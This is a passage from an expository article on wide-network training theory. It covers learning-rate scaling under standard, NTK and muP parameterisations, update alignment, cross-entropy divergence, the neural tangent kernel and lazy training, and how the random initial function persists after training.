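The standard column follows from the gradient of the output weights, which is proportional to the last hidden layer's activations and therefore of order 1. A constant learning rate would change each output weight by order 1 and the output by order n, so the learning rate has to shrink like 1/n. The gradients of the hidden weights pass through output weights of size 1/√n, so with this learning rate each hidden weight changes by only order n^(−3/2). The aligned sum over n inputs raises the effect to order 1/√n, which still vanishes as the width grows.

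muP uses smaller output weights, which allows a constant learning rate, and enlarges the first layer's updates with a multiplier of √n. Yang and Hu checked the learning-rate prediction on ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. The largest usable learning rate fell like 1/n in the standard parameterisation and stayed constant in muP.

Mean-field and muP have identical lower rows because they differ only in how they divide a factor between the initial weights and the multiplier, and in the learning rate. Moving a factor from the initial weights to the multiplier leaves the output unchanged and rescales the gradient, which a different learning rate can offset. By the same argument, Everett and colleagues treat the standard and NTK parameterisations as equivalent if each layer has its own learning rate. With the single learning rate in the table, these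 two differ in the first layer, whose movement shrinks like n^(−3/2) in the standard parameterisation and like 1/√n in the NTK parameterisation.

### Does the alignment last?

The predicted exponents apply when the number of training steps stays fixed as the network gets wider. Real networks have a finite width and may train for many more steps than there are neurons in a layer. People who tune the standard parameterisation also often find that the best learning rate falls with width more like 1/√n than 1/n.

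With Adam, alignment directly affects the best learning rate. Adam makes each weight's step about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. For ΔW x_t to be of order 1, the learning rate in a hidden layer must be of order n^(−p). In a network 10,000 wide, that is of order 1/10,000 if p is 1 and 1/100 if p is ½.

Everett and colleagues suggested that the theory may overstate alignment in practice. They trained Transformers with 1.9 billion parameters using Adam and measured an alignment exponent during training for the full weights W_t acting on the current activations x_t. The exponent started at 0.5, as expected for random weights. In the output layer it peaked above 0.9 early in training under muP and mean-field, and between 0.7 and 0.8 under the other two parameterisations. In the feed-forward layers it never exceeded 0.8.

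They then tested learning rates based on p = 1 and on p = ½ in language models of fourteen widths, from 128 to 16,384. The largest had 26.8 billion parameters, and each model trained for 50,000 steps. If a rule accounts for the effect of width, the best base learning rate should be the same at every width. With Adam and p = 1, the best base learning rate scaled as n to a power between −0.02 and −0.06 under the standard, NTK and muP parameterisations. With p = ½, the power was between −0.58 and −0.69, so the learning rate still had to fall by roughly another factor of √n. The final losses did not consistently favour either value of p. At the largest size, the standard parameterisation did slightly better with p = 1 (2.572 against 2.575), while muP did slightly better with p = ½ (2.590 against 2.599). The learning-rate trends favour p = 1 for Adam, even though the measured alignment was lower.

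Haas and colleagues argue that the measurement is misleading because W_t contains the large random matrix W_0. In the 4,096-wide example, the random matrix and the update each map the input v to a vector of length about 1, and the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has length 1.41. The combined matrix has an exponent of 0.54, although the update is perfectly aligned and has an exponent of 1. Everett and colleagues chose the combined measure because it determines the size of the activations, but the right learning rate depends only on the alignment of ΔW.

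Haas and colleagues measured the two terms separately in Transformers of several widths trained with AdamW. They divided the length of ΔW x_t by the product of the spectral norm of ΔW and the length of x_t, which gives 1 for perfect alignment. This ratio tended to fall during training, but by similar amounts at different widths. Even after about 2,000 batches, the fitted exponent for how the ratio scales with width was much closer to 0 than to −0.5, the value that would explain learning rates of 1/√n.

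They preferred the spectral norm because updates from different examples accumulate in different directions. Suppose the example matrix receives 100 rank-one updates of norm 1, with mutually orthogonal input directions and mutually orthogonal output directions. Each of the 100 inputs still gets a response of length 1 from ΔW, and the spectral norm of ΔW is still 1. But its Frobenius norm is now 10, so an exponent based on typical entries drops from 1 to 0.72.

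For Adam, however, this choice has a drawback. The learning rate controls the size of the update's entries and therefore its Frobenius norm. If the updates of wider networks spread over more directions, each input produces a smaller response at a given learning rate, and a measure based on the spectral norm can fail to reflect this reduction.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, trained LLaMA-type language models with AdamW. They used the Frobenius norm to measure the ratio of the current update's alignment to the current weights' alignment. muP assumes that this ratio grows like √n. It depended on width at first but soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks.

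They attribute this to the number of tokens (pieces of text) in each batch. The update contains one term from the token itself, which aligns perfectly with its activations, and one from every other token, which aligns only by chance. If the tokens are unrelated, the chance terms add up to about √(B/n) times the token's own term, where B is the number of tokens and n is the number of inputs to the layer. With their batches of 1,048,576 tokens and a layer with 2,048 inputs, the chance terms would be about 23 times as large as the token's own. Early in training, different tokens produce similar gradients, so the update stays well aligned, but the gradients become less similar later.

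*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) also used entry sizes, but measured the accumulated update ΔW separately from the initial weights. The models in the paper rescale the rows or columns of each weight matrix to length 1 before every step. The exponents for ΔW were briefly high, then settled between about 0.5 and 0.6. A learning rate proportional to n^(−3/4) for the hidden and output layers transferred across widths slightly better than muP's rule.

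Their exponents come from individual models, however, so they mix the effect of width with constant factors. For example, if alignment were four times weaker at every width, the exponent measured in the main model, which is 1,224 wide, would be 0.2 lower. The learning-rate result is more direct evidence because it compares models of different widths, from 8 to 40 attention heads (parallel units within a Transformer layer). If p is ¾, the learned part of a hidden layer shrinks like n^(−1/4) under muP's 1/n learning rate, so making the network 16 times as wide would halve it.

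These measurements differ on how the learning rate must change with width to keep ΔW x_t the same size, but none of them shows that updates stop mattering in wide networks.

### Cross-entropy and diverging outputs

Haas and colleagues propose a different explanation for the large learning rates of standard networks, based on the loss. A classifier has one output, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the derivative stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits are. The derivative of the squared error, by contrast, is f − y, which grows with the output.

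In a standard network with n = 10,000 and a learning rate of order 1/√n, well above the 1/n limit in the table, the first step changes the output by order 100. With squared error, the next step starts from an error of about 100 and changes the output by order 10,000, and training breaks down. With cross-entropy, the error can't exceed 1, so each later step changes the logits by order 100 at most. The logits diverge as the network gets wider, but the probabilities can only move towards 0 or 1.

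Haas and colleagues proved the following results for networks with at least two hidden layers, a smooth approximation of ReLU, one example per step and a fixed number of steps. The learning rate is n^(−α), where n is the width. For α of at least 1, training is stable under both squared error and cross-entropy, but the change in the hidden layers shrinks to zero as width grows. For α of at least ½ but below 1, training explodes under squared error. Under cross-entropy in this range, the logits grow like n^(1−α) but the activations and gradients stay bounded, which they call the controlled-divergence regime. For α below ½, training is unstable under both losses.

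The hidden activations beyond the first layer change by order n^(1/2−α) in this regime. At α = ½ their initial and learned parts are comparable at any width, while the learned change in the logits exceeds f_0 by a factor of √n. Hidden layers can therefore learn even when the initial function is of order 1, because the output is not bounded as Yang and Hu's theorem assumes. The first layer changes only by order 1/n. A two-layer network has no further hidden layers to destabilise, so it can be trained with a constant learning rate under cross-entropy. Its hidden activations then change by order 1 after two steps, and its logits grow in proportion to the width.

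The experiments used fully connected networks up to 16,384 wide and GPT-type language models up to 4,096 wide, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In eight-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest stable learning rate fell with width n, roughly as 1/n under squared error and as 1/√n under cross-entropy. It also fell as 1/√n in language models trained with plain gradient descent. The best learning rate was often close to the largest stable one, which would explain why tuned standard networks don't follow the 1/n rule.

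Cross-entropy can't fully explain why the best learning rate fell roughly like 1/√n in models trained with Adam, because this happened only when the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, had trainable scale factors. Without these, the exponent of n moved towards −1. Each scale factor acts on a single activation, with no sum over n inputs, so it needs a larger learning rate than the weight matrices do.

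Everett and colleagues recommended using Adam with standard initial weights and a separate learning rate for each layer, constant for the first layer and proportional to 1/n for the rest. This lets every layer learn, and in their language models the best learning rate hardly changed with width. Haas and colleagues found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the best learning rate kept falling as width grew. They attribute this to the term W_0 Δx, the initial output weights applied to the change in the activations, which makes the logits diverge.

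The number of outputs can explain why the two results differ. With ten classes and a width of 4,096, the formula for Gaussian matrices implies that an aligned Δx can produce up to about 21 times the response of a random one. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. Shigida and colleagues used 100,352 tokens and a width of 1,224, for which the largest possible gain is 1.11. They measured q = ½ in the output layer and took this as evidence against the value of 1 that muP assumes. But a matrix with those dimensions keeps the measured exponent below 0.52 however well Δx aligns with it. The aligned growth would appear only at widths much larger than the vocabulary.

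## Why do very wide networks barely move, and what does the neural tangent kernel predict?

With the factor 1/√m in front of the sum, a few training steps move each neuron's weights by only order 1/√m. But fitting a dataset can take thousands of steps, and many small movements could add up to a large one. Each update is proportional to the remaining errors, so the total movement depends on how fast those errors shrink, a rate determined by the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

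### From one gradient step to a kernel

Take N training examples and half the squared error as the loss. Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the trained weights. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW = η Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) ∇f(x_i).

If the step is small, the output at any input x changes by the gradient there times the change in the weights:

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · ΔW = η Σ_i K(x, x_i) (y_i − f(x_i)), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

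This formula underlies the step-by-step split. K is the NTK, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced and named. The weights appear in the formula only through K and the current outputs, so if K stays fixed during training, the outputs obey a linear equation with an exact solution.

In the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, K(x, x′) is x · x′ times the fraction of neurons that are on at both inputs. For a random Gaussian weight vector and two inputs at an angle θ, the probability of being on at both is (π − θ)/2π. With inputs of length 1, a very wide untrained network thus has

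K(x, x′) = cos θ · (π − θ) / 2π.

This is ½ for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and zero at a right angle. The randomness of the initial weights averages out over many neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the fraction that are on at both inputs typically differs from its limit by half a percentage point.

If the output weights also train, the kernel gains an extra term: the product of a neuron's activations at the two inputs, averaged over neurons. This average is exactly the covariance of the initial function f_0. Two inputs at a right angle now affect each other, with a kernel value of about 0.16.

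Jacot and colleagues build the kernel of a deep network by repeating this calculation at each layer. Without biases, the rule for ReLU is

K_{l+1} = K_l · P_{l+1} + C_{l+1}.

P_{l+1} is the probability that a neuron in the newest hidden layer is on for both inputs, and C_{l+1} is the covariance of the untrained outputs computed from that layer. K_l · P_{l+1} accounts for learning in the lower layers, and C_{l+1} accounts for learning in the output weights.

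Jacot and colleagues proved that the neural tangent kernel becomes deterministic as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, one after another. It then depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the initial variances, and it stays constant over any finite training time if the accumulated training signal stays bounded, as it does with the squared loss. The proof that it stays constant requires a twice-differentiable nonlinearity, so it does not formally cover ReLU, but they did not expect that restriction to matter.

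### The solution for a fixed kernel

Let X stand for the list of training inputs, y for the list of targets, and K without arguments for the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Let the steps become infinitely small, and measure time t as the learning rate times the number of steps. The errors then satisfy

d/dt (y − f_t(X)) = −K (y − f_t(X)), so y − f_t(X) = exp(−Kt) (y − f_0(X)).

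Here exp(−Kt) is the matrix exponential. Since the errors determine how the output changes everywhere else, the output at a new input x follows too:

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ [I − exp(−Kt)] (y − f_0(X)).

I is the identity matrix and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. If K has no zero eigenvalue, the exponential vanishes in the end, leaving

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f_0(X)).

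Multiplying the initial errors by K⁻¹ gives the total contribution that each training example must make, accounting for how each example's updates affect the others. Multiplying those contributions by K(x, X) then gives the change in the output at x. At a training input, the initial function f_0 cancels and the output equals the target, but at other inputs part of f_0 generally remains.

For example, if two training inputs are 60 degrees apart, the kernel matrix has ½ on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. The sum of the two errors decays as exp(−2t/3) and their difference as exp(−t/3). Suppose the output at x_1 starts 1 too low and the output at x_2 starts correct. At t = 3, the output at x_1 is still 0.25 too low, and the output at x_2 is 0.12 too high because the updates for x_1 also raised it. Further training removes both errors. The output at an input halfway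 between the two ends up 0.54 above its initial value.

With more examples, the errors split into N patterns, the eigenvectors of K, and each pattern shrinks at a rate given by its eigenvalue λ. (With steps of finite size, each step multiplies a pattern by 1 − ηλ, so the learning rate η must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue.) These rates can differ greatly. Jacot and colleagues used a network 10,000 wide to estimate the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading pattern has almost the same value for every image, so such a network corrects its average error about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They took this as a reason to stop training early, since patterns with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier.

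To test the prediction, Jacot and colleagues gave ReLU networks a target that differed from f_0 only by the pattern with the second-largest eigenvalue. If the kernel stays fixed, the outputs should move to the target in a straight line. They tried widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks followed this line more closely. The narrower networks also seemed to converge faster, which they thought might be because the kernel grew during training. In a separate experiment, the kernel of a network 500 wide grew visibly over 200 steps, while at a width of 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

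The fixed-kernel solution also gives the movement of the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, write out the accumulated update at every time t. At the end of training it is a sum of the initial gradients ∇f_0(x_i), with coefficients K⁻¹(y − f_0(X)). Its squared length is therefore

‖ΔW‖² = (y − f_0(X))ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f_0(X)).

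The squared length of the weight change depends on width only through the kernel, which converges to a limit as width grows. In the two-example problem the squared length is 2.25, so the weight matrix moves a distance of 1.5. For a network with 10,000 neurons and 100 input coordinates, the initial matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 1,000, and the root-mean-square movement of a neuron is 0.015. With a million neurons the matrix still moves 1.5, but its initial norm is about 10,000 and the root-mean-square movement of a neuron is about 0.0015.

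Very wide networks barely move, then, because fitting the data requires a fixed total distance in weight space, and a wider network spreads it over more neurons. (A large multiplier on the output can have the same effect in a narrower network.)

Because of the factor K⁻¹, the parameters must move further to fit some targets than others. In the example, the squared distance would be 3 if both outputs were too low by 1, but 6 if one were too low by 1 and the other too high by 1. The second pattern has the smaller eigenvalue of K. It requires more movement because opposite corrections at similar inputs produce updates that partly cancel.

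### Why few gates flip

These formulas assume a fixed kernel. In the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, the kernel can change only when gates flip, and Du and colleagues proved that few gates flip if the network is wide enough. Their argument starts by counting the neurons near their switching point.

At an input of length 1, a neuron's weighted sum starts as a standard Gaussian. If its weight vector moves by at most R, the sum also changes by at most R, so the gate can flip only if the sum started within R of zero. The Gaussian density peaks at about 0.4, so this has probability at most 0.8R. If R is 0.02, at most about 1.6 per cent of the gates can flip.

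Small movements therefore leave the kernel nearly unchanged. Each entry of the kernel matrix is an average over neurons, and a neuron's contribution changes only if its gate flips at either of the entry's two inputs. The expected change in each entry is at most 1.6R, so the expected changes across all N² entries sum to at most 1.6N²R. Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. In a wide network, the smallest eigenvalue starts at ¾λ_0 or above with high probability. This eigenvalue stays above ½λ_0, whichever way the neurons move, as long as none moves further than a small constant times δλ_0/N², where δ is an allowed probability of failure.

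That lower bound makes the error fall exponentially, even if the kernel keeps changing a little. Every error pattern shrinks at a rate of at least ½λ_0, which gives

‖y − f_t(X)‖ ≤ exp(−λ_0 t/2) ‖y − f_0(X)‖.

The total movement must then be small. By the gradient formula, a neuron's speed is at most √(N/m) times the length of the error vector. The sum of an exponentially shrinking quantity over all time is finite, so no neuron ever moves further than

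2√N ‖y − f_0(X)‖ / (λ_0 √m).

(The corresponding bound in Du and colleagues' continuous-time proof lacks the factor 2, but this does not affect the way the width scales.)

The reasoning looks circular because small weight movements keep the kernel stable, a stable kernel makes the error fall exponentially, and this exponential fall keeps the movements small.

Du and colleagues complete the argument by comparing two distances. Neurons can move a distance of order δλ_0/N² without changing the kernel too much, and this limit does not depend on the width m. The distance they need to move shrinks like 1/√m, so it falls below the limit in a wide enough network.

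If some neuron in such a network eventually moved further than allowed, then under continuous training there would be a first moment when a neuron reached exactly the allowed distance. Until then, every neuron would have stayed within that distance, keeping the kernel stable and making the error fall exponentially. But then no neuron could have moved further than the needed distance, which is shorter than the allowed one. This is a contradiction, so no neuron ever reaches the allowed distance.

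For gradient descent with discrete steps, Du and colleagues use induction over the steps. They set a learning rate of order λ_0/N² and treat the few neurons near their thresholds as a small perturbation. They also extend the continuous-time proof to training both layers, which requires an extra logarithmic factor in the width.

### How wide is wide enough?

Requiring the needed distance to be smaller than the allowed one gives the theorem's condition on the width. For inputs of length 1 and bounded targets, m must be at least of order

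N⁶ / (λ_0⁴ δ³).

This is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. With the proof's constants, a 90 per cent guarantee for the two-example problem above takes roughly 40 million neurons. Yet with 10,000 neurons, the linearised solution moves no neuron further than 0.023, so at most about 1.8 per cent of the gates at either input could switch.

The proof requires such a wide network because it allows all the gates near their thresholds to flip in the most damaging combination, and because it uses very simple probability bounds, which Du and colleagues expected others to improve. Their experiments used 1,000 random examples, for which N⁶ is 10¹⁸, but at widths they could train, the proportion of flipped gates was already smaller in wider networks.

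The condition also requires λ_0 to be positive. Du and colleagues showed that λ_0 is positive if no two inputs are parallel, which for inputs of length 1 rules out duplicates. No network, whatever its width, could fit two copies of one input with different targets. But a positive λ_0 can still be tiny. If the inputs in the two-example problem were one degree apart instead of 60, the smallest eigenvalue would drop from 0.33 to about 0.003. The width required by the theorem scales with the inverse fourth power of this eigenvalue, so it would grow by a factor of nearly 200 million. Real datasets often contain near-duplicates, so the eigenvalue condition can matter as much as the number of examples.

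Du and colleagues credit Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang with observing that most gates do not change during training. Unlike the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, Du and colleagues' result covers ReLU networks of finite width and unlimited training time, but it is limited to one hidden layer. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) and work by Zou, Cao and colleagues on deep ReLU networks showed that the weights of sufficiently wide deep networks also move little from their initial values. Depth complicates the argument because changes in lower layers can flip a layer's gates, and each layer's gradient also depends on the weights above it.

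Lee and colleagues completed the argument from small movements to an accurate linearisation. Their theorem assumes the squared loss, a kernel with a positive smallest eigenvalue, and a learning rate below 2 divided by the sum of the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. That limit would be 2 in the two-example problem. Under these conditions, the difference between the network and its linearisation is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the width. The bound holds throughout training and at every input of length at most 1, so it covers predictions as well as training error. For ReLU networks, their experiments are more reliable evidence than the theorem.

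### Real networks against their linearisations

Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers, each 2,048 wide, on 256 CIFAR-10 images to tell horses from planes, using the squared loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The network's outputs on individual images, a random sample of its weights, and its training and test losses all closely followed the predictions of the linearised network.

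The network's own kernel at initialisation gave better predictions than the infinite-width kernel. At width n, the initial kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by order 1/√n because it comes from a finite random draw. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images, and the kernel changed by only about 1/n during training. The random draw of the initial weights therefore affected the kernel more than training did in these lazy networks.

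A larger test used a wide residual network, an image network with connections that skip some layers. It had 1,024 channels (the convolutional equivalent of width) and was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with momentum, in batches of eight, again using the squared loss. The real and linearised networks had similar outputs, losses and accuracies throughout training.

Lee and colleagues also trained 100 networks from different initial weights to check the role of the random start. Each network had three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons with tanh, a smooth nonlinearity. The average output and the spread between networks both matched the theory's predictions during training.

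The error of the linearisation fell as the width increased and rose with the number of training examples, so a network wide enough to be lazy on 256 images may not be lazy on 50,000. If the error follows the 1/√n bound, halving it takes four times the width. The experiments also used learning rates small enough for the continuous-time formulas to apply. They show that networks of realistic width and architecture can train lazily under favourable settings, but not that networks tuned for performance do so. Lee and colleagues noted that some layers of modern networks may be far from the lazy regime.

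### Cross-entropy and long training

The proof of laziness relies on the squared loss, which gives each output a finite target. Cross-entropy with ordinary labels has no such target. Suppose there are two classes and a single output f, and the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The error signal is the probability the network gives to the wrong class, 1/(1 + exp(f)). This never reaches zero, however large f becomes, so f keeps growing.

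For a single example with a fixed kernel value of ½, the output obeys

df/dt = ½ / (1 + exp(f)).

Starting from zero, f reaches 5 at about t = 305 and 10 at about t = 44,000. At late times f is close to ln(t/2), and the error signal is close to 2/t. The proof therefore fails at the step that adds up a neuron's movement over all time. That step works when the error shrinks exponentially, because its total is then finite, but the total of 2/t grows like ln t without limit.

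The movement still carries a factor of 1/√m, so for any fixed training time a wide enough network stays lazy. But no single finite width is guaranteed to keep it lazy for all time. According to Du and colleagues, Li and Liang's earlier result for cross-entropy likewise needed a width that grew with the desired accuracy.

With one easy example, the failure is almost entirely theoretical. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the linearised calculation moves each open neuron by 2f/100. To move a neuron by 1, f would have to reach 50, which takes a time of about 10²². Real data can require much more movement, because fitting similar inputs with opposite labels involves the small eigenvalues of K.

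Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the kernel cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit for all time. Their theorem covers fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width and depth, when all their main weight layers are trained on two classes without regularisation. At some time and for some pair of inputs, the kernel must differ from the limit by at least λ_0/2N².

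The argument is by contradiction. If the kernel always stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above a positive constant. The outputs at all the training inputs would then grow without bound, so at least some of the weights would too. When every layer is trained, the kernel contains products of weights and activations, so it would also grow without bound, which contradicts the assumption.

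The proof that the weights grow without limit therefore assumes that the smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel of an actual network tends to infinity, and how fast it departs from its limit. The guaranteed departure can also be very small, such as 1/72 of λ_0 with six training examples.

Their experiments showed much larger changes. They trained a network 2,000 wide on six points around a circle with alternating labels, for 10,000 passes through the data. The outputs grew in magnitude at all six points, and the kernel changed substantially from its initial form. In a network 500 wide trained on MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two classes, kernel values at three selected inputs also diverged over 100,000 passes.

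Lee and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem. Under cross-entropy, the error of their linearisation became much larger late in training if the network and its linearisation had already separated before the logits began to grow steadily. This growth is slow, whereas the logits that Haas and colleagues studied diverge within a few steps when the learning rate is too large for the width.

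Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two changes to the training objective that restore laziness. One adds a penalty of ½β‖W − W_0‖² to the loss, with β > 0, which pulls the weights back towards their initial values. The other uses targets that give every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing, which replaces targets of 1 and 0 by values such as 0.95 and 0.05. With either change, the difference between the network and its linearisation is at most of order (log n)^c/√n throughout training, where c depends on the architecture. (For label smoothing with a separate logit for every class, this applies after subtracting the average logit, which does not affect the probabilities.)

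The penalty works because it limits the total distance. It is zero at the start, and continuous gradient descent never increases the sum of loss and penalty. At all times, therefore,

‖W_t − W_0‖ ≤ √(2 · initial loss / β).

The bound does not depend on the width, so a wider network again spreads the same distance over more neurons. In the one-example problem with f_0 = 0, the initial loss is ln 2, and β = 0.01 limits the distance to about 12. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the root-mean-square movement per neuron is therefore at most 0.12.

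Label smoothing works by giving the outputs a finite optimal value. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the best value of f is ln 19, or about 2.9. The error signal is zero at that value and again shrinks exponentially as training approaches it. However, the theorem requires a wider network as the smaller target gets closer to zero, and the constant in the proof worsens exponentially in one over that target.

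Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-and-even MNIST experiment with both changes. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing, it stabilised, but noticeably far from its initial value. With the penalty at β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even though the network was not especially wide.

Their theorem assumes infinitely small steps. It also assumes a twice-differentiable nonlinearity, so, like the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, it does not formally cover ReLU. It does not cover ordinary weight decay either, which pulls the weights towards zero instead of W_0. Plenk and colleagues cite earlier work showing that under continuous training with ordinary weight decay, an infinitely wide network's output eventually shrinks to zero everywhere.

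## At which inputs does the initial function survive lazy training?

Two terms of the fixed-kernel solution contain the initial function f_0. Collecting them gives a new division of the trained output:

f_∞(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [f_0(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f_0(X)].

The learned part is what the network would output after training if its initial function were zero everywhere. The surviving part, f_0(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f_0(X), is what remains of f_0 after training. The term K(x, X) K⁻¹ f_0(X) is the kernel's prediction of f_0(x) from the values of f_0 at the training inputs, so the surviving part is the error of that prediction. It is zero at every training input, and its size elsewhere depends on how well those values determine f_0(x).

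This is the lazy-training version of the split that Jeffares and colleagues derived. The surviving part of the initial function does not depend on the training targets y.

### One training example

Take the two-layer network with every weight, including the output weights, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and train both layers. There is one training input x_1 with label 1. The test input x is at an angle t to it, and both have length 1. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, so the learned part at x equals the kernel value:

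K(t) = [sin t + 2(π − t) cos t] / 2π.

The part of the initial function that survives training is f_0(x) − K(t) f_0(x_1). Over random initialisations, it has mean zero and variance ½ + ½K(t)² − 2K(t)C(t), where C(t) is the covariance of f_0 given earlier.

| Angle to the training input | Learned part | Standard deviation of surviving part | Share of f_0's variance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
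| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.34 | 23% |
| 60° | 0.47 | 0.57 | 65% |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.68 | 92% |
| 180° | 0 | 0.71 | 100% |

The learned part and the surviving part of the random initial function are equally large near 54 degrees. The learned part is larger below that angle and smaller above it, however wide the network is. Raising the label from 1 to 3 triples the learned part, leaves the surviving part unchanged, and moves the crossover to about 83 degrees. The length of x doesn't affect which part is larger, because without biases both parts grow in proportion to it.

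More training data shrinks the surviving part of the initial function at a test input x only if some of it lies in roughly the same direction as x. Suppose 100 training inputs are all at right angles to one another and to x, with half the labels +1 and half −1. By symmetry, every example has the same kernel value with x, so their contributions cancel and the learned part is exactly zero. The surviving part has a standard deviation of 0.59, barely less than with a single example. This case approximates independent random inputs in a high-dimensional space, which are nearly at right angles to one another.

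### The effect on test error

The same division holds for losses other than the squared loss, as long as the loss reaches its minimum exactly where the outputs equal the targets. This excludes cross-entropy with ordinary labels. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, showed that under any such loss, a network with a fixed kernel ends at the weights closest to W_0 among all those that fit the data. The choice of loss affects only the path the weights take to get there. They trained a ReLU network on four points of the curve sin(4x), once with the squared error and once with the fourth-power error, and the two final functions overlapped at all the test points.

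The initial function f_0 survives away from the training inputs because training makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the data, and fitting the data does not require removing f_0 there.

A second theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives the cost. If f_0 has mean zero over random draws, then

average test error = test error from a zero start + average squared size of the surviving part,

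where the test error is the squared difference from the true function. The cross term between the two parts disappears because the surviving part also has mean zero. In the one-example problem the initial function therefore adds 0.32 to the expected squared error at 60 degrees and 0.46 at a right angle. A particular draw may happen to reduce the error, but a random start can't do so on average. A start chosen with knowledge of related tasks could, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

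The formula for this split accurately predicted the outputs of two very wide trained ReLU networks at new inputs. One network had two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons and was trained on ten points of sin(4x). Its output fluctuated between the training points, and removing the initial function f_0 gave a much flatter curve. The other had a single hidden layer of 100,000 neurons and was trained on 400 examples of Boston house prices. Removing f_0 made its test error much smaller.

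In these experiments, the first network's initial weights were ten times as large as a common rule prescribes, and the second network's were five times as large. The first network has three layers of weights and the second has two, so this scaling multiplies f_0 by roughly 1,000 and 25, respectively. The experiments are good evidence for the formula, but they show more damage than would occur at ordinary initial scales.

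What survives between training points is mostly the fine detail of f_0. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, made this precise for networks with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons and a single number as input. They proved that the change f_∞ − f_0 is, to within order 1/√n, the least curved function that corrects the initial errors. Curvature here means the integral of the squared second derivative, with a weighting that depends on the distribution of the initial weights. For uniformly distributed weights and biases with a wide enough range of biases, the weighting is constant and the change is a natural cubic spline, the standard smooth curve through a set of points. (The theorem first subtracts a straight line from the targets. Without that adjustment it holds approximately.)

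The surviving part is then f_0 minus a spline through f_0's values at the training points. In this setting, the slope of a very wide network's f_0 follows a random walk as the input increases, so between two training points a distance h apart, the typical size of the surviving part is proportional to h^(3/2). Halving h shrinks it by a factor of about 2.8.

The gaps close far more slowly in high dimensions. Chen, Li and Lin (2024) proved in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* that learning a function f* starting from f_0 gives exactly the same error as learning f* − f_0 starting from zero. This holds at every stopping time, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. Even if f* is smooth, f* − f_0 is as rough as f_0, which is very rough compared with the functions that the kernel learns easily.

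As a result, the squared test error falls no faster than N^(−3/(d+3)), where N is the number of examples and d the dimension of the inputs. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 20 times as many examples. Chen and colleagues' proof of this limit assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In their experiments with five and ten dimensions, the error fell visibly faster as N grew when f_0 was removed, even though they chose the best stopping time both with and without it.

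Chen and colleagues read their result mainly as evidence against the theory. Ordinary networks start with a non-zero f_0 and still do well on images with hundreds or thousands of pixels, where the predicted rate would be too slow to be useful. Chen and colleagues also estimated that the functions behind MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a similar set of clothing images are much smoother than f_0, so f_0 should noticeably increase a lazy network's error. The argument is fair, but a rate describes only how the error falls as data grows. If f_0 is small compared with the targets, its contribution can stay unimportant at the values of N used in practice.

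### Directions that the training data never enter

The component of a neuron's initial weight vector w_r at right angles to all the training inputs never changes, even if the network is not lazy. By the gradient formula, each example changes w_r by a multiple of its input x_i, so every step of plain gradient descent, and therefore the total update, lies in the span of the training inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). This is true at any width and learning rate, with small batches or momentum, and for the first layer of a deeper network.

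Let x lie in the span of the training inputs and let z be at right angles to it. After training, neuron r's weighted sum at x + z is

w_{r,T} · x + w_{r,0} · z.

The neuron responds to z with its initial weights. Training can change z's effect on the output only through the gates and the later layers.

In the infinitely wide lazy network even that influence cancels in one respect. The kernel depends only on lengths and angles, so x + z and x − z have the same kernel values with every training input. Their learned parts are equal and f_0 receives the same correction at both, which gives

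f_∞(x + z) − f_∞(x − z) = f_0(x + z) − f_0(x − z).

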